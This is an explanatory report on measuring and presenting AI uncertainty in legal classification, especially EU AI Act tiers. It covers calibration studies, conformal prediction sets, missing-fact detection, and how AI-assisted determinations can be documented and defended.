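The paper recommends decision models as a cheap check, so the author's interests matter. Demir, the sole author, works at the University at Albany and lists no link to any company that makes such models. The paper has no statement on funding or competing interests. Its code, data and model outputs are public, and it reports the comparison in which Gemini performed best.

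The generative models were mostly small, cheap versions running with little reasoning, so their makers' strongest models may do better. The missing answers were also an artificial feature of the test. But a model could make the same mistake with the CV tool if a user asks which of the AI Act's four exceptions covers it, because the question leaves out the possibility that none does.

Calibration can improve with training. Demir fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 10,000 examples. When trained on Jev's probabilities, the model reached 64% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025. When trained on the correct answers, it reached 75% accuracy with nearly the same ECE, 0.023.

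### Consumer chatbots on Indian contract law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three AI chat services in early 2026 with 60 short scenarios based mostly on established Indian and English cases. Each service had to give a verdict, cite a statute and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The study counted a wrong verdict with a rating of 9 or 10 as a high-confidence error.

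| Service | Right | Average confidence | High-confidence errors | Share of all 60 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 53 | 9.4 | 4 | 6.7% |
| Perplexity | 46 | 8.8 | 9 | 15.0% |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | 41 | 9.1 | 19 | 31.7% |

ChatGPT was the most confident service but had the fewest high-confidence errors, because it was wrong less often. The rate of high-confidence errors therefore reflects accuracy as well as calibration. The share of wrong answers given with high confidence separates the two better. Meta AI rated all 19 of its wrong answers 9 or 10, so a user who double-checked only answers rated 8 or lower would have caught none of them. ChatGPT gave ratings that high to 4 of its 7 wrong answers, and Perplexity to 9 of its 14.

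With only 60 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 16% for ChatGPT and from 21% to 44% for Meta AI. A rating of 9 out of 10 is not the same as a 90% probability, and John and colleagues say their figure is not a formal measure of calibration. They prompted each service to act as a senior jurist equivalent to a Supreme Court judge and to give a "definitive verdict", which may have raised the ratings. The model behind Meta AI was not disclosed.

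The services did worst on ten scenarios about a 2018 amendment and related changes, getting seven, six and five right. Perplexity invented a seven-day notice period where the statute requires at least 30 days. Another scenario asked whether the amendment applied to contracts signed before it. India's Supreme Court had ruled in 2022 that it did not, but withdrew that judgment in 2024, leaving the question open. Meta AI treated the matter as settled and rated its confidence 10 out of 10, which was too high for an open question whichever answer it gave.

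### What confidence should predict when experts disagree

Every measure so far needs a right answer to score against. When experts disagree, researchers usually treat the majority's label as the right answer. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) argues that this is unsound if the disagreement is genuine. Suppose a large panel of lawyers classifies 100 products, and for each one 70% say "exempt" and 30% say "high-risk". The majority label is always "exempt", so a model that answers "exempt" with 99% confidence every time scores as almost perfectly calibrated. But a company that consulted one of those lawyers at random would have a 30% chance of being told "high-risk".

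Standard corrections can make calibration worse when the correct label is ambiguous. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's scores by a constant chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, tested it on artificial data in which the labels for one group of examples were split 70–30. The expected calibration error fell from 3.3% to 1.1% when measured against the majority labels, but rose from 6.3% to 9.6% when measured against labels drawn from the actual split.

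They propose fitting the correction to individual experts' labels. One randomly chosen label per example worked about as well as the full set of votes. The real data consisted of images and everyday sentences, but if the result carries over to law, a company could give each file to one randomly chosen lawyer instead of a whole panel.

In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) trained LegalBERT, a small, older model, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They compared its probabilities with both the outcomes and the share of judges who voted each way. If five of seven judges (71%) found a violation and the model gave a violation a 95% probability, the distance from the vote would be 0.24. Temperature scaling brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, cutting its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.24 to 0.03,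 but increased its average distance from the judges' votes from 0.26 to 0.37.

Calibrating the model conflicted with matching the judges' votes because the judges were unanimous in most of these cases and the model was often wrong. Matching a unanimous vote requires a probability near 100% for the right outcome, but a model that makes many mistakes has to give lower probabilities to be calibrated. On the split votes, scaling brought the probabilities closer to the judges' (from 0.41 to 0.28). Xu and colleagues attribute this to flatter probabilities across all cases, and they found almost no link between how hard a split case was for the model and how evenly the judges had split.

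For the CV tool, "70% exempt" could mean a 70% chance that the Court of Justice would rule the tool exempt. A company facing a fine would want this figure most. But checking whether such figures are calibrated takes many rulings, and the high-risk duties for recruitment don't start until December 2027. Regulators' decisions may provide an earlier test, but a court can overturn them.

A model's 70% confidence could also mean that 70% of experts would call the tool exempt. A company can check this now by sending the documents to several lawyers, but the share of experts who agree is not the chance that they are right. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first and each lawyer independently has a 70% chance of being right. A majority of three to two is then right with a probability of 70%, while a majority of thirty to twenty is almost certainly right, even though the share is 60% in both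 cases. Real lawyers' mistakes aren't independent, so a large majority is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests.

Until there are rulings to test against, it is probably better to compare a model's confidence on borderline products with the share of experts who agree with its classification, as long as nobody presents that share as the chance of winning in court. A single percentage also doesn't show why the model is unsure. A model might give 70% for a hiring tool because the documents don't show whether recruiters can sort applicants by flagged employment gaps, which the company can find out, or because lawyers with all the facts still disagree, which more documents won't change.

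When there is little evidence, a range conveys the uncertainty better than a single figure. If five lawyers split three to two, the share of all such lawyers who would side with the three could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Ranges are harder to score, because a range of 0% to 100% is never wrong. Over many products, a model's 90% ranges should contain the true share of experts about nine times in ten. Among models that meet this standard, the one with the narrowest ranges is the most useful.

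## How to show uncertainty in a classification

Suppose a model classifies the CV tool as exempt in fourteen runs and high-risk in six. The company couldn't work out what to do next from a report of "70% exempt", because the split could come from a fact missing from the documents, a vague rule, or the model's own variation from run to run.

| Cause | Example for the CV tool | How to detect it | What to do |
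|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fact | Nobody has said whether recruiters can hide flagged applicants | The runs settle on different labels once the prompt includes one answer or the other | Ask the product team |
| Vague rule | A gap flag may or may not "evaluate" a person | Lawyers who have all the facts still disagree | State the competing readings |
| Model noise | Some runs misread the tool as ranking applicants | The reasons for the odd answers conflict with the documents | Rerun, or change the method |

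A case can be uncertain for more than one reason. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker in Colorado who quit within a week of a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. The worker's claim for unemployment benefit depends on whether the cut was "unreasonable" and whether the worker objected to it. The file doesn't mention an objection, so an official has to ask the worker. The answer won't settle whether the cut was "unreasonable", because that term is vague.

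Vagueness and noise are harder to separate. If a rule supports two readings, the model may adopt either one at random in a given run. This probably happened in the split appeals, where an expert found sound reasoning behind opposite answers. More runs would then produce the same two readings, in proportions that might not match how lawyers or judges would divide.

Missing facts are easier to test for, because the company can supply the fact and see what changes. *U-Space* (2026) uses pairs of questions built this way. In one pair, a shipping bill can't be worked out because the handling charge "was never recorded", and the matching question gives the charge as 85 pounds. *U-Space* treats ambiguity as a separate category, which includes a question about two vans where "it" was three-quarters full and could mean either van.

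A single uncertainty score doesn't make these distinctions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an error predictor that relied on how much a model's answers varied. For one ambiguous question, it estimated a 73.8% chance of error, although the answers varied because the question allowed several. A predictor with a separate signal for ambiguity estimated a chance near zero.

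### What a label, a vote and a disclaimer leave out

A single label hides how the runs split. A majority vote makes the label more repeatable but discards the minority's reasons, which are the best clue to why the runs disagreed. Voting also cannot supply a fact missing from the file, because every run lacks it. Afane and colleagues removed key facts from unemployment cases and told GPT-5.2 to withhold judgment when it lacked information. With a majority vote over several lines of reasoning, it still decided 42% of the incomplete cases.

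A blanket disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes, please verify" appears on every answer, so readers can't use it to identify the doubtful ones. Still, the evidence on disclaimers is better than this limitation suggests. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer two hard reasoning questions from the US law school admission test, then answer again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. By design, the advice was right about half the time. Some participants saw a standard disclaimer, some saw the model's less probable words highlighted in red, and others saw an argument that didn't state the model's answer.

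Of these, only the disclaimer made people significantly better at telling good advice from bad. Highlighting made them reject more bad advice, but they also seemed to reject more good advice. The disclaimer result is fragile, because the researchers tested many comparisons and this one only just reached significance (p = 0.04). Final accuracy didn't clearly differ between the groups, and the disclaimer brought no such improvement when people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Bo and colleagues also caution that people who see the same warning every day learn to ignore it (alarm fatigue). A compliance officer who reads hundreds of classifications would probably stop noticing the disclaimer.

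### Reporting the spread across runs and phrasings

To report the spread, a company writes several phrasings of the question with identical facts, runs each one several times, and counts the labels separately for each phrasing. A combined total can hide differences between phrasings. For example, five phrasings run four times each might give fourteen "exempt" labels and six "high-risk" labels. Every phrasing might have split roughly three to one, or three might always have given "exempt", one always "high-risk", and one an even split. In the second case, the label depends on the wording, and someone should check whether one phrasing changed the facts by accident.

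Counts of actual labels are also safer than a single confidence measure. *Generative Gap Filling* points out that Choi's two measures gave very different results for the same contract dispute. Paraphrasing the question reversed the model's answer at least 28% of the time when judged by token probabilities, but at most 3.5% of the time when judged by stated confidence.

Readers may take agreement among repeated answers as proof that the answer is correct. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), participants saw ten answers to the same prompt, and one said that this gave "a little bit more confirmation". In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a small study of ChatGPT users, some participants said they grew more confident after seeing the same answer several times. But a model can repeat a mistake, as Jev often did on the contracts.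 A company that reports "20 out of 20" should also report how often the model's unanimous labels matched its lawyers' labels on past products.

### Abstaining below a tested threshold

Instead of reporting every doubtful label, a company can have the system abstain and send those cases to a lawyer. It needs a threshold, which should depend on what mistakes cost. Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, gives a simple rule: accept the model's label if

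chance of error ≤ cost of a review / cost of a wrong label.

If a lawyer's review costs €1,000 and a wrong label costs €20,000, the company should accept a label without review only when the chance of error is 5% or less. The threshold can differ by label. If wrongly calling a product exempt costs €100,000 and wrongly calling it high-risk costs €10,000, the company should require at least 99% confidence to accept "exempt" and at least 90% to accept "high-risk". The rule assumes that the lawyer is always right and that the model's confidence is calibrated, which the company can't take for granted.

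It therefore has to test the threshold on products that lawyers have already classified. It runs the model on these products, picks a threshold using some of them, and measures the error rate on the rest. If it chose and tested the threshold on the same products, the error rate would look too low, because the threshold would be partly fitted to chance patterns in that sample. Demir tuned thresholds on 30% of the case-law passages and reported results on the other 70%.

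The test needs more cases than many companies have. Even if the system makes no mistakes on the products it accepts, the company needs at least 59 of those products to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). The threshold is also valid only for the configuration tested, as Yorke's experiment showed, so the company has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

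In Demir's results, the best policy depended heavily on how serious a wrong citation was compared with an unnecessary review. When the two counted equally, using a decision model alone was about as good as any combination of models. When a wrong citation counted ten times as much, the best policy for most pairs of models sent over half the passages to a person, and wrong citations fell to about 2% or less. Nobody has measured the true ratio for legal research. Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should choose the threshold, not the vendor, because the user knows how serious a mistake would be.

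Telling a model that it may answer "unknown" does not replace a tested threshold, because models given the same instruction can use that answer at very different rates. In *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025), most models often answered "unknown" when asked to verify that one case had overruled another, but GPT-5 did so on only 3 of 236 questions.

### Returning a set of labels

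A system can also return the set of all labels that remain plausible. With conformal prediction, the system chooses these sets so that they contain the right label at a rate the user picks in advance. This works with any model, even one whose confidence is badly calibrated.

Suppose a company has 99 past products labeled by its lawyers and wants the set to miss the right label at most 10% of the time.

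1. It runs the model twenty times on each past product and records the share of runs that gave the lawyers' label.
2. It subtracts that share from 1 to get a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly. If 14 of 20 runs gave the right label, the score is 0.30.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The general formula for the position is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the error target and n is the number of past cases. Here that is 0.9 × 100 = 90.
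4. For a new product, it scores each possible label in the same way and returns every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.80, the set includes every label that appeared in at least 20% of the runs. An interview scheduler that the model classifies as "not high-risk" in all twenty runs gets only that label, while the CV tool, whose runs split fourteen to six, gets both.

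*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the guarantee with a simple argument about ranks. If the new product is no different in kind from the 99 old ones, its score for the right label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case it falls at or below the cut-off and the right label is in the set. With fewer than nine past cases, no cut-off can meet a 10% target, and the company has to return every label.

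The 90% target is an average over many products and many possible samples of past cases. Suppose that 80 of 100 new products are easy and 20 are borderline. Sets that contain the right label for 78 of the easy products and 12 of the borderline ones meet the target, but they fail on 40% of the borderline products. So the company can't say that the CV tool's set has a 90% chance of being right. The long-run rate also depends on which past cases happen to be in the sample. With 99 past cases, it could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

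A guarantee of 90% coverage for each individual product would be more useful, but no method can provide this exactly from a finite sample without assumptions about the data, as Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*. They instead try to improve coverage where a model is confidently wrong, and mostly succeed on image datasets.

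A system could meet its overall target and still miss every case in a rare tier. If only 2 of the 99 past products were prohibited, for example, it could leave "prohibited" out of every set. The company could set a separate cut-off for each tier, but it would need at least nine prohibited products to set the one for that tier. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (2026) offers a compromise that guarantees an average across tiers, which gives a rare tier more weight than its few cases otherwise would.

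The argument also depends on the new product resembling the old ones. If the 99 were mostly chatbots and the company starts selling hiring software, the new product's score no longer has an equal chance of every rank. New guidance can also make some of the lawyers' old labels wrong, in which case the sets will match the outdated reading of the law at the promised rate. Some methods adjust the cut-off whenever a set turns out to have missed the right answer, but they need to learn that answer promptly, and a company classifying products may not learn it for years. The practical remedy is for lawyers to relabel the affected cases and for the company to recalculate the cut-off.

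### Conformal prediction on human rights cases

Saka, of JudicialMind, tested conformal prediction on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system read the facts of each case and output a set of labels for whether the court had found a violation. If the set held one label, the system decided the case, and if it held both "violation" and "no violation", a person reviewed it. With Claude Opus 4.8, the sets contained the court's actual finding 91.3% of the time, against a target of 90%.

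The best version decided only 14% of the cases but was right on 96.8% of them. That accuracy is less impressive given that the court had found a violation in 89.8% of all the cases, so always answering "violation" would have been right that often. The result comes from a simple word-frequency model, and Saka had language models score only 200 of the cases. The system was supposed to keep errors below a chosen limit for each label, with at most a 5% chance of failing. For "no violation", the rare label, it exceeded the limit in 46% of the trials.

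Saka also used statistical formulas to combine a language model's scores for separate paragraphs, and reports that this was safer than using the model's overall probability. With Opus, it raised the share of would-be errors sent to a person from 69% to 87%. But the system decided only 21.5% of cases itself, down from 50.6%, and its wrong decisions fell only from 7.3% to 4.7% of all cases. By these figures, about 22% of its automatic decisions were wrong, compared with 14% when it used the overall probability. The share of errors caught is hard to interpret without this error rate, because sending every case to a person would catch all the errors.

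The Strasbourg court has decided thousands of cases that researchers can use for this. No comparable collection exists for AI Act tiers, so a company would have to rely on its lawyers' labels. The guarantee would then cover agreement with those lawyers, not with a court.

A set such as "exempt or high-risk" also doesn't show which label is more likely or what the reader should do, and Hullman and colleagues note that readers have to invent their own way of choosing. A cautious company might always follow the stricter label. For a yes-or-no question, a set with both labels is an abstention. Sets are more informative when there are more options. For example, "procedural or preparatory exception" narrows the lawyer's question by ruling out two of the four exceptions.

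### Naming the fact that would change the result

When uncertainty comes from a missing fact, the most useful output is a question about that fact. Afane and colleagues tested whether models could recognise when facts were missing, using 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado. In 56% of the questions, they withheld one to four facts needed for a decision.

The table shows how often some of the systems gave the right result. For an incomplete case, the right result was to withhold a decision.

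| System | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, told to check for missing facts | 68% | 90% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist (SPEC) | 89% | 89% |

Without special instructions, Sonnet denied benefits in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a disqualifying fact. Strict instructions mostly fixed this problem for GPT-5.2, but it then withheld decisions in many cases where it had all the facts.

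The researchers' own method, SPEC, did well on both. One step lists everything the law and official guidance require. Another checks the file against that list and, for each requirement, either quotes the passage that meets it or marks it as unaddressed. A final step reviews the list and the findings and decides whether any gap could change the outcome. If so, the system withholds its decision and names the missing fact. When the researchers merged all the steps into one, accuracy on incomplete cases fell from 89% to 75%.

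These gaps were simpler than those in real files, because someone had created them by deleting a known fact from a complete story. In real files, people contradict each other, and lawyers may disagree about whether a fact matters. The same researchers also wrote the method and the test, and the official guides behind them aren't public.

A company can adapt the idea to the CV tool by listing the questions that decide the tier and marking those it can't answer from the documents. It then reruns the classification with each possible answer. The report should begin by naming any missing fact that changes the label. Nobody needs to find the other missing facts.

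### Two reports on the CV tool

A typical tool might report the result like this:

> Not high-risk. The system performs a narrow procedural task and is exempt under Article 6(3). AI-generated answer: please verify.

A more useful report would separate the causes of the doubt. The lawyers' views and all the run counts below are invented for illustration.

> We recommend treating the tool as high-risk until the product team confirms whether recruiters can sort or hide applicants by the gap flag. If they can, the tool is probably high-risk, because the flag would act as a filter. If they can't, it is probably exempt, but the rule is open to dispute. One reading is that the flag only reports a calculation on dates, much as exempt software reports whether an accreditation is confirmed. The other is that a gap matters to recruiters only for what it suggests about a person, so flagging it is an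 evaluation. Two of our three lawyers prefer the first reading. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft. We ran the model 20 times on each version of the facts, using five phrasings. One "high-risk" answer in the second row below wrongly assumed that the tool ranks applicants.

| Facts given to the model (invented counts) | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| The documents as supplied | 14 | 6 |
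| The documents, plus "recruiters cannot sort or hide by the flag" | 17 | 3 |
| The documents, plus "recruiters can sort or hide by the flag" | 2 | 18 |

The missing fact changes the number of "exempt" answers from 17 to 2, so it accounts for much more of the doubt than anything else. Of the three "high-risk" answers in the second row, two depend on the disputed reading and one is a mistake. A company that saw only the first row might hire a lawyer to interpret the rule before asking its own engineers how the screen works.

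### How readers use displayed uncertainty

Accurate confidence labels can help people a great deal. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw advice from a simulated AI marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. When right advice was marked high confidence and wrong advice low, the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. When the labels were reversed, it raised accuracy by only 2 points. People often followed wrong advice marked high confidence and rejected right advice marked low confidence.

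These conditions are extreme, because real confidence scores are rarely completely right or completely reversed. But the experiment suggests that an untested confidence score can be almost useless to the reader. Readers can't be expected to notice the problem. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence* (2024), only 26% of the people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. People who worked with the overconfident AI misused its advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people whose AI was well calibrated.

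People sometimes reject an AI's judgment even when it is given with high confidence. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants judged whether someone was lying after seeing an AI's verdict. When a less accurate AI judged with high confidence that the person was lying, participants' ratings moved 39.5 points away from its verdict on average, compared with 22.6 points when it judged with high confidence that the person was truthful. A company might also resist a high-confidence "high-risk" label, which is similarly unwelcome, but nobody has tested this.

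Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining to some participants why the AI was uncertain made no difference to how confident they were or how much they said they relied on the AI. This counts somewhat against the longer report on the CV tool, although that report includes a request for the reader to find out a fact, which those explanations may not have included.

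Having an AI to ask can also discourage people from leaving a question open. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people without AI declined to judge in 36% of their answers. When people could ask an AI, they almost never declined, although they were still free to. The system may therefore need to return "inconclusive" by default when a key fact is missing, because a reader who sees a label is unlikely to set it aside.

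Some experimental evidence supports showing sets of labels. Conformal sets grow when the model is less sure. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found in a randomised trial that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that were equally likely to contain the right answer.

Most of these participants were members of the public doing puzzles or general tasks, and there is less evidence on legal users. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), lay people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues ran survey experiments with law enforcement and legal professionals, who said they were sceptical of algorithms but were still willing to use algorithmic advice. Professional scepticism may therefore offer less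 protection than expected.

People may check an AI's work more carefully after seeing it make mistakes. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they check citations that an AI gives them. Students who had come across several invented citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. Students who check more will also find more invented citations, so we can't tell from the survey which causes which. A company could safely give its reviewers similar experience by mixing some known errors into their training files.

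### The demand for a plain answer

One objection to showing uncertainty is that the company needs an answer. It has to either set up a risk management process for the CV tool or not, and it can't meet the high-risk duties in proportion to the probability that they apply. A small firm may have asked a model precisely because it couldn't afford a lawyer, and a page of competing readings leaves the firm to settle the question itself. Hedging can also protect the adviser instead of helping the reader, since an adviser who writes that a tool "may" be high-risk can claim to have been right whatever happens. Most sentences in the compliance checkers' reports contained a hedge. Delay also does harm, especially to people waiting for unemployment benefits. Saka calls a tool that escalates every case "worse than useless" because the user pays for both the model and the lawyer.

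Much of this is a fair objection to vague reports, but a report can be uncertain about the law and still definite about what to do. The longer report on the CV tool begins with an instruction the company can follow today: "treat the tool as high-risk until the product team answers". A hedge shifts responsibility to the reader when it leaves them to work out what is in doubt. The writer can avoid this by naming the missing fact and the person who can supply it. A bare label also leaves the company responsible, because the company will pay any fine if the label is wrong, without having had the chance to ask about the missing fact.

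This reply works less well for vague rules. A small firm can ask its engineers about a filter, but it can't settle what "evaluate" means, and following the stricter reading may mean doing compliance work the law doesn't require. Knowing the source of the doubt still helps, because the firm could remove the gap flag and sell only the table of dates, which would almost certainly not be high-risk.

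## Whether an AI-assisted determination can be defended

If the company keeps the gap flag and decides that the CV tool is exempt, it may have to justify that decision years later, when the model it consulted is no longer available. A determination is reproducible if someone can obtain it again from the recorded inputs and procedure. It is defensible if its reasons and evidence can withstand review by a regulator or court. Reproducibility does not make a determination defensible, since a company can reproduce a wrong answer indefinitely by storing it. It is also not required, because a lawyer's careful memo can be defensible even if the lawyer would not write it the same way again.

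### What the provider has to record

Under Article 6(4) of the AI Act, a provider that relies on an exception must document its assessment before the product goes on sale and show it to national authorities on request. The Act doesn't prescribe a form for this assessment, although it lists in detail what the technical documentation of a high-risk system must contain. The provider can consult a model, a lawyer or both, but it remains responsible for the assessment.

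The provider must also register the system in an EU database. According to the Council of the EU, one aim of the 2025 proposal to amend the Act was to reduce this burden. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the July amendments, kept the duty but shortened the form. It deleted the 2024 text's entries for a short summary of the provider's grounds and a list of the countries where the system is available. The provider must still name the exception it relies on. Anyone who looks up the CV tool will therefore see that the company claims the procedural exception, but the reasons will be only in the company's own file.

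It is less clear when these duties start. The amendments postponed the classification rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027, but the new wording covers systems "classified as high-risk", which an exempt system is not. The registration rule is in a part of the Act that the postponement doesn't mention. The sensible reading is probably that nobody has to document an exception before the classification rules apply. Still, an assessment takes little enough work to be worth writing early.

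The date of the first sale also matters. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the provider significantly changes the design, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the company starts selling the CV tool in early 2027 and a regulator later finds it high-risk, the high-risk duties may not apply until the company significantly changes the tool's design. To rely on this, the company would have to show which version it sold first, and when.

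### How an authority can challenge the classification

Article 80 requires a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for product rules, to evaluate an exempted system if it has "sufficient reason" to think the system is high-risk. Under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 80*, the authority bases the evaluation on the conditions for exemption and on the Commission's guidelines. The guidelines aren't binding, but their use in these evaluations gives them considerable practical weight.

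If the authority finds the system high-risk, it requires the provider to make the system compliant. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 80*, a provider that fails to do so faces fines and provisional measures, which can include taking the product off the market.

An evaluation could start in several ways. A rejected applicant can complain to the authority, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes. An equality body worried that gap flags disadvantage parents can ask the authority for the company's documentation. Under the 2026 amendments, the authority must request that documentation from the company where necessary. The authority can also search the register for doubtful exemptions.

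The authority makes its own evaluation, and Article 80 does not require it to defer to the company's reading. It can therefore reject even a well-documented assessment. The company's method still matters because Article 80 provides for fines when a provider has misclassified a system in order to avoid the high-risk requirements. The obvious defence is a file showing that the company seriously tried to classify the system correctly.

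Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can itself bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. Suppose a company's model split fourteen to six on whether the CV tool is exempt, and an authority asks for the assessment. If the company hands over a single "exempt" answer as though it were the whole result, it might be fined.

### The product and the tool that classifies it

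Different duties apply to the CV tool and to the AI model that helps to classify it. Even if the CV tool is high-risk, the classifying model probably isn't. The closest entry on the high-risk list covers AI that helps judicial authorities to interpret facts and law and to apply the law to the facts, and a company classifying its own product is not a judicial authority. The same software might well be high-risk if its maker sold it to judges.

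The Act's accuracy and testing requirements for high-risk systems therefore don't apply to the classifying model. If the model is a chatbot, its provider has only the transparency duty. The company that uses it must take steps to help its staff understand AI, but the amended rule doesn't require the company to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

A wrong answer from a lightly regulated tool can therefore take a high-risk product outside the high-risk rules, at least until an authority notices the error. As a safeguard, the Act holds the product's provider responsible for the classification, regardless of who or what suggested it.

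### Four kinds of reproducibility

People who ask for a "reproducible" AI decision often don't specify what should stay the same when the decision is repeated. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes several possibilities for banks that let AI agents make credit decisions. Four of them apply to the CV tool.

| What stays the same | How to test it on the CV tool |
|---|---|
| The outcome today | Ask the question twenty times now and count the most common label |
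| The recorded past outcome | Ask now and compare the label with the one in last year's file |
| The material process | Check whether the runs make the same findings on the points that decide the tier |
| The text | Compare the outputs word for word |

Han currently measures the outcome by averaging stability over a set of cases. A model whose stability on three products is 100%, 90% and 70% scores 87%.

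A model can have one kind of reproducibility without the others. Han gave 32 invented financial cases, such as loan applications and money-laundering alerts, to four successive releases of Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release matched the first release's usual answer on every case, but agreement then fell to 29 of 32. The cases that changed in the third release were not the same as those in the fourth, so a bank that tracked only the total could not have told which old decisions to check.

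In another test, Han ran a small Llama model at temperature zero, first as a single agent and then as a chain of ten agents passing reports to one another. Each setup gave the same verdicts every time, but the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases. When Han left the temperature unset, the ten-agent chain's text varied between runs on all 32 cases, and its verdict varied on 25.

Outcomes can also become more repeatable because a system has largely stopped distinguishing between cases. This happened in a chain of forty agents with temperature unset, which escalated all eight money-laundering alerts. Its average stability was 87.5%, up from 75% with five agents.

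The material process is the hardest to measure, because someone has to decide which differences are material. Han counted two runs as matching if they contained the same numbers and mentioned the same permitted actions at every stage. A single agent passed on 8 of the 32 cases, and the longer chains passed on none. A statement and its negation can match under this rule, and longer chains have more stages that must match. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the four kinds differ than of how often each one fails.

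### Which kind a reviewer needs

The lawyer who approves the CV tool's classification needs to know whether the outcome is stable today, because split results suggest that the case may be doubtful. When the company later changes its model, it can rerun its old files and compare the new labels with the recorded ones. A changed label doesn't show that the old one was wrong, but looking for changes is an easy way to choose which files to reopen.

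A market surveillance authority needs none of the four to decide the tier, because it applies the legal conditions itself. To judge whether the company acted in good faith, it needs the material process: which facts the company relied on, which reading of the rule it chose, and what it did about contrary answers. The authority doesn't need to rerun the model for this, because an output saved in March is better evidence of what the model wrote then than any later output. Han's theory allows for this, because under it explanation and reproduction are two routes to verification, and whether one is enough depends on the standard of review.

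Reproducing a model's output word for word is mainly useful for checking that the company's records are complete and unaltered. A time-stamped hash can show that nobody has altered a saved output since the decision, but not that the company saved every output. Deterministic computation can help an auditor check for missing outputs. If the company commits in advance to running seeds 1 to 20, an auditor with the same set-up can regenerate all twenty answers and compare them with the saved ones.

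Han also gives a lower limit on how much a company has to keep:

H(B) ≥ H(T | Y).

Here B is the stored record, T the material process, Y the outcome, and H measures information in bits. The record must contain at least as much information as the outcome leaves open about the process. For example, "exempt" could refer to any of the Act's four exceptions. If all four were equally likely, the record would need at least two bits (log₂ 4) to identify the right one. As Han points out, meeting this minimum is not enough, because a company can store huge logs that omit the fact that decided the case.

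### Sound reasons or repeatable answers

One objection is that a record cannot make an answer defensible if the model might not give the same answer again. If the model classifies the CV tool as exempt with one seed and high-risk with another, the decision is arbitrary, because the company's duties depend on a random number that has nothing to do with the tool. Two companies with identical tools could end up with different duties.

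The main reply is that legal review examines the reasons given for a decision. A judge may sign an opinion that a clerk drafted, and an appeal court doesn't ask whether the clerk would have written the same draft on another day, even though the clerk might have been swayed by whichever precedent came up first. The important thing is that the judge understands and accepts the reasons and can defend them. A company's lawyer can adopt a model's draft in the same way. The reasons are then the lawyer's own, so it matters little whether the draft accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

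This reply depends on how much the model is allowed to do. Han distinguishes systems that assist, recommend, act with approval and act alone. When an agent refuses a loan by itself, nobody has adopted its reasons, so the bank can only point to the agent's own process. There is much less to verify when a model drafts a memo for a lawyer.

The reply seems right about what justifies a classification, but it depends on the lawyer actually exercising judgment. As the split appeals suggested, a lawyer who sees only one draft may find it sound whichever side it supports. In that case, the seed still determines the classification, even though a lawyer signed it.

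A company can also exploit the variation. Suppose a model classifies the CV tool as exempt in 30% of runs. If the company repeats the question until it gets that answer, up to five times, it will succeed 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The reasons in the draft it keeps may be respectable, and nobody could tell from them alone that the company had repeated the question.

Repeated runs are therefore a useful check on the reviewer, even though repeatability doesn't make an answer right. When the runs split, the lawyer should read the best draft on each side and write down why one is weaker. The model's instability then matters much less, because the lawyer has dealt with the argument that another run would have produced. If neither draft is clearly weaker, the lawyer should record in the file that the question is open. The company can still choose a reading, but it should apply the same one to its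 next similar product.

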